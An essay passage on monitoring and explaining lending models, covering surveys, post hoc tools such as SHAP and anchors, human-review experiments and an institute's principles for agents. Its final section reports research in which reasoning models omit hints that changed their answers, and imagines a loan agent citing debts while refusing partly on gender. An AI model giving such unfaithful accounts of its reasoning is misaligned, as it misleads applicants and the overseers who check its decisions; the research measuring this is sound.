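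The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety's own survey, *The State of Production ML in 2025* (2025), draws on 135 responses. Monitoring was the most common challenge, named by 42 per cent, three percentage points fewer than in 2024. Of those who answered the question on monitoring tools, 41 per cent relied mainly on software built by their own organisation. The practitioners chose to take part, so the figures describe only them, not the industry, as the Institute acknowledges in its *State of Production ML reports*.

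The survey has no results on explainer services, but they may be rare because many teams make few live predictions. Forty-three per cent of respondents said that fewer than one in ten of their models made predictions in real time. Most of these respondents' models process cases in batches, perhaps overnight, so a team can produce explanations in the same batch without a separate live service. The survey also has little information about domain experts' experience, because only 7 per cent of respondents were business or domain practitioners.

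In a smaller study, *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at banks, online retailers and technology firms. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool". The teams could easily see that their data had shifted, but often needed an analyst to tell them whether a sales campaign, a holiday or a fault had caused the shift.

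This is close to what Saucedo recommended, but much less organised. Only two of the seven groups had turned expert knowledge into automatic checks, such as an alarm when a model that normally flags 5 per cent of cases suddenly flags 20 per cent. In five groups, at least some of the knowledge stayed in people's heads and reached the engineers through informal requests or complaints. A company that works this way involves domain experts, but it may lose their knowledge when they leave and has little to show an auditor.

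There is also little evidence on how well the tools work in real use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five had no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluated monitoring on a live system.

### Alibi's licence and upkeep

The 2021 paper describes Alibi as open source, but Seldon has since moved it to a source-available licence. Anyone can still read the code, but such a licence may restrict how people use it, often in commercial products. This matters because Alibi was intended to make explanations ready for production. A bank that wants to run it beside a live model should check the terms first.

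Development has also slowed. Version 0.9.6 is dated 18 April 2024 in the repository. In a later one-year snapshot, bots had opened 22 of the 30 proposed code changes, and the maintainers had accepted seven of the 30. People still use the library, which had about 13,500 downloads from the Python package index in a recent month, though some downloads of most packages are automated.

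## Where the argument meets its limits, 2022 to 2026

Saucedo warned in a May 2022 interview with the technology news site The Next Web, published as *AI has a dangerous bias problem*, that the tools that explain a model can themselves be biased. His interviewer, Thomas Macaulay, attributed this to the software rule "garbage in, garbage out".

Alibi can have this problem because it creates altered applicants from the training data. In Saucedo's loan data, two thirds of the people are men. When a rule leaves out a woman's gender, most of her altered copies will probably be men, so the rule's measured precision will depend mostly on how the model treats men. An average can then hide errors for women. Suppose an explainer describes the model correctly for 95 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women. If nine applicants in ten are men, its overall accuracy will be 92.5 per cent, and a team that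 checks only that figure won't notice that the explainer is wrong for 30 per cent of women.

The harm can also affect the advice that rejected loan applicants receive. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) traces this problem to imbalanced loan records, which skew how the model represents some groups. That skew distorts the importance that explanation tools assign to each input, and people in those groups end up with fewer realistic ways to reverse a refusal.

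Saucedo again recommended human oversight in proportion to the risk. Grace (2022), in *How To Overcome AI Biases*, quotes him on high-stakes tools whose ambiguities the buyer cannot understand: "it's a risk that should not be taken". He also wanted operators to justify the whole process around a model, from obtaining the data to the final output. That is a larger task than explaining an output, and some philosophers and lawyers think it is more important.

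### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation of a decision gives its causes, while a justification gives reasons why it is acceptable. The Reserve Bank of India requires lenders to tell rejected loan applicants the main reasons in writing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers what a bank could write if its model combines several hundred decision trees. The bank could name the input that a local approximation ranked highest, or the change that would have reversed the decision. A loan officer could instead write a sentence afterwards, which might be an excellent justification but have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

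Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, make the same distinction using terms from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is what counts in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and knows the donation service will test for it. His suspicion explains why he gave blood but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting patients at risk.

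They argue that post hoc tools are supposed to give motivating reasons but can't. LIME, for example, gives the weights of a simple linear model as the reasons an applicant was refused. Another applicant would get different weights, because a linear model can approximate a nonlinear one near a single case but not everywhere.

A shared taxi ride illustrates the method behind SHAP. The ride costs $10 for Alice alone, $15 for Bob alone, and $20 for both. Alice adds $10 to the bill if she comes first and $5 if she comes second, so her share is the average, $7.50. That may be a fair way to split the bill, but she doesn't add $7.50 in either case. Likewise, SHAP's figure for an applicant's income is an average over hypothetical calculations, not a record of the calculation the model made.

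Babic and colleagues think people can trust a model that nobody can explain if it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical case for how it distributes benefits and harms. Patients trust paracetamol, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works, because clinical trials have tested it and regulators have approved it. They think the ethical case is needed even when people understand the system. Anyone could understand a simple formula for allocating donor organs that marks down people who drive red sports cars, but nobody should trust it.

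The paper's main analogy is an appeal court, which reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without asking what actually motivated the judge. But a credit model doesn't write an opinion, so someone at the bank would have to supply reasons for a decision they didn't make. Babic and colleagues concede that the judge's motives would matter if there had been a bribe. Discrimination is a similar exception, and much more common in lending. If a model rejects a woman because of her gender, she has a complaint even if her debts would have been a sound reason to refuse her.

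In another of their examples, a health service treats the sickest flu patients first, then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White patients. White patients may be sicker, or the service may be missing illness in Black patients, which could undermine the justification. The refusal rates alone don't show which is true. Finding out requires explaining how the system judged who was sick.

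Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, make the legal case against post hoc explanations. They object that these explanations are not unique, are not sincere, and come after the fact. A rejected applicant therefore can't use them to plan, learn the actual reasons, or decide whether anyone deserves blame. Saucedo got two different anchors for one applicant, which supports the objection that the explanations are not unique.

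The charge of insincerity is less convincing for anchors and counterfactuals, because they make claims about the model's behaviour that a bank can test. If a bank tells an applicant that $5,000 less debt would have meant approval, it can check this by running the model on the altered application. Babic and Cohen see more value in models simple enough to read, and want organisations to be open about any loss of accuracy.

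Casacuberta, Guersenzvaig and Moyano-Fernández (2022), in *Justificatory explanations in machine learning*, look for justification in the choices people make while building a system. They want teams to write a short document explaining how they understand the key concepts in the field, how that understanding shaped their decisions, and why those decisions were reasonable. In their example, a team building an app that tracks snoring to protect its users' health needs some idea of what "healthy" means before it can decide how much snoring is too much.

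Such a document would have helped with xai's loan example. A team that had to define "creditworthy" would probably have noticed that its data did not record repayments. Casacuberta and colleagues admit that a team's written reasons may not be its real ones, and that readers may understand the reasons and still disagree. They ask only that an outsider be able to see what guided the team.

This work supports the Institute's view that people, not software, have to justify a system. Babic and colleagues also explain what makes a decision justifiable, which the Institute's procurement framework does not. But the framework includes a question about whether suppliers use SHAP and LIME, and in Babic and colleagues' view, a yes gives the buyer little reason to trust the system.

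### What a flawed explanation can still do

An explanation doesn't have to be complete to be useful to an expert. Saucedo's anchor would give a bank's lawyer a reason to investigate, whatever its flaws. A tool only has to point to real faults often enough to justify the time spent on false alarms.

A field experiment with loan evaluators supports this. Tian Lu, who worked on it, describes the results in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The evaluators used a very accurate algorithm, and only some of them could see the main factors behind its recommendations. Seeing the factors did not make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it made their disagreements more likely to be right, because they could spot cases where the factors contradicted each other. Evaluators working with the algorithm rejected fewer qualified applicants without approving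 significantly more who later defaulted, though those who disagreed with it too often made the decisions worse.

Explanations can also expose unfairness, if people choose to read them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a US lender, using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. The avoidance faded when the explanations looked purely financial. A bank that rewards loan officers for repayment should therefore not let them choose whether to read the explanations.

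### Reviewing with and without explanations

Saucedo's argument depends on reviewers catching a model's mistakes. Three experiments from 2026 measured how often people rejected wrong advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that combines several kinds of data.

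In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 US radiologists, who averaged nearly 14 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 real cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received one of three kinds of advice from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

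| Experiment | Type of explanation | Wrong advice rejected without it | Wrong advice rejected with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* | Language model's reasons | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* | Experts' reasons | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Reasons in plain language | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning | 69.4% | 69.6% |
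| Spitzer and colleagues | Five possible diagnoses | 69.4% | 20.0% |

The radiology figures cover cases where both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. The small fall in the third row could easily be due to chance.

The LSAT result is the most encouraging. The published rates imply that the AI answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly. Participants who saw only its answers scored 48.5 per cent, less than if they had copied them all, but those who also saw its reasons scored 72.5 per cent. A reader can check an argument against the text of an LSAT question because the text contains everything needed to answer it, but a loan officer can't check a prediction of default that way.

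Step-by-step reasoning raised the radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone, and by 7.2 points compared with receiving a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge the advice, but their figures only partly support this. The step-by-step advice was itself correct more often, in 80 per cent of cases compared with 75 per cent. Radiologists also followed a correct diagnosis 94 per cent of the time when the reasoning behind it was wrong, and 91 per cent when the reasoning was right, which suggests that many did not examine the reasoning closely.

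Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in a statistical analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice, but the advantage disappeared in the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

Over-reliance also appears in lending. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy, then revise their answers if they wished after seeing an AI's prediction. People relied on the AI too much whether they explored its explanations on a dashboard or through a chat assistant, and an assistant powered by a language model made this worse. He and colleagues suspect that the explanations made people feel they understood the AI better than they did. In another loan experiment, Cau (2025) found that counterfactual explanations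 improved accuracy but explanations based on the applicant's features did not.

A warning about an AI's bias may change people's behaviour even when the warning is meaningless. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 non-experts make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The chart's figures came from a random number generator, but people showed less sex and ethnic bias with the recommendations and chart than when they worked alone. Adding the chart to the recommendations improved fairness only marginally, so part of the gain may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had deliberately balanced.

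Expertise is more clearly useful when it adds information the model lacks. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when decisions used more soft information, knowledge that is hard to record in a table, such as an owner's reputation. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

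Human review can also make discrimination worse. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines systems that flag a model's uncertain predictions for a person to review, much like xai's manual review band. A lender may then refuse someone the model would have approved. If those refusals fall mostly on one group, its members are worse off than they would have been with the model alone.

In most of these studies, people reviewed one case at a time. Saucedo also wanted experts to help design and evaluate the model. In the doctoral thesis *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) concludes that experts often either over-rely on AI or refuse to use it, and that they reject many explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their work. Like Saucedo, Simkute recommends that experts and developers work together, with their continuing collaboration as the basis for any explanation tools.

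### The principle rewritten for frontier models

In 2026, the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety replaced its eight principles with *Nine commitments for responsible AI*, which is for teams that deploy, combine or adapt AI systems. The document lists failures and controls under each commitment, and the table gives one failure and one control for each.

| Principle | Example of a failure | Example of a control |
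|---|---|---|
| Human Augmentation by Oversight | Review in name only | Approval gates for consequential actions |
| Fairness by Calibration | Further training that shifts behaviour unnoticed | Separate evaluations for different groups |
| Explainability by Justification | Stated reasoning that diverges from behaviour | Model and system cards |
| Provenance by Reproducibility | Past steps that nobody can reconstruct | Fixed versions of models, prompts and settings |
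| Reskilling by Design | No retraining for affected workers | Workforce impact assessment |
| Evaluation by Observability | Unnoticed drift after launch | Tests that draw on past incidents |
| Trust by Privacy | One user's data in another's session | Separate memory for each user |
| Safety by Security | Agents with permissions beyond their task | Simulated attacks and monitoring |
| Human Alignment by Intent | No definition of what the system must never pursue | Audits of behaviour against the stated intent |

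The third principle now describes frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, as "black boxes by design". According to the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety, building such a model into a larger system can make it more opaque or more transparent, so practitioners have to keep the key components understandable and accountable.

It names three failures. Two concern agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, such as searching files and sending messages. Some agents have steps too convoluted for any operator to follow from start to finish. Others lack deterministic flows, which give the same result every time, where a task needs them. The third failure is stated reasoning that diverges from what the model did.

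The Institute proposes these controls:

- interpretability and attribution tools, in proportion to the risk of the output
- outputs that refer to sources a reader can check
- model and system cards, which state what a system is, what it was evaluated on and where people should not use it
- infrastructure for "semantic root cause analysis", a term the Institute does not define but which probably means tracing a bad result back through the content of each step
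- a record of any trade-off between explainability and performance, weighed against the field's need for justification

Under the principle, part of the explanation comes from experts, but none of these controls gives an expert a task. The approval gate under the first principle comes closest, but a loan officer could satisfy it by approving an agent's refusals all day without reading them, which would still be review "in name only". The experiments on over-reliance suggest that attaching an explanation to each refusal might not help.

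### Why the older tools do not carry over to agents

Suppose a bank replaces its credit model with an agent that reads an application, retrieves the applicant's credit file, compares both with the lending policy and writes to the applicant. With the old model, Alibi could swap one marital status for another from the training data. It has no list of alternatives for a paragraph in which an applicant explains a missed payment, and the bank probably has no access to the language model's training data. Swapping words at random would often produce nonsense.

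Text also has far more inputs than a table. For a general model, calculating SHAP values exactly requires going through every subset of the inputs. Twelve columns have 4,096 subsets, but a 1,000-word application has about 10³⁰¹. Practical versions sample the subsets, but someone still has to choose what counts as one input and what replaces a missing word.

The outputs are also harder to compare. An anchor's precision is easy to measure when the output is "approve" or "reject", but not when it is a refusal letter whose reasons may change. Language models often generate text partly at random, so even the decision may vary. If the agent refuses the same application 90 per cent of the time, even a rule that fixes every detail will have a precision of about 0.90, below the 0.95 that Saucedo required.

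Each of the agent's steps also depends on the ones before it. If the agent retrieves the wrong person's credit file, an explanation of the final step may correctly name the debts in that file without exposing the mistake. The mistake would be visible in a log of every step. Rerunning the whole sequence on hundreds of altered applications would be slow, and the bank would have to stop the agent from sending real letters during these runs. For agents, the Institute's advice on simpler workflows and reconstructable steps is therefore more practical than its advice on attribution tools.

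Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone can give the "reasons or principal factors" behind a large language model's output, as a proposed Canadian law would require. But a bank can test an agent by changing one fact, such as the applicant's gender, and comparing refusal rates over many runs. That would show whether gender affects decisions, though not at which step.

### When stated reasoning leaves out the cause

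Unlike an ordinary credit model, a language model can also write out reasons for its answer. Those reasons may not describe what produced the answer, and Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are then little help in verifying the model's reasoning.

Researchers can measure this by adding something to a prompt that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the model mentions it. Anthropic did so with its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Averaged over several kinds of hint, Claude mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and R1 in 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so current models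 may have different rates.

The bank's agent could fail in the same way. It might refuse a woman a loan partly because of her gender but write that her debts were too high. That could be true and a good reason to refuse, so a loan officer who read the letter would find the justification sound. The bank would have to change her gender in the application and run the agent again to discover that gender had mattered.
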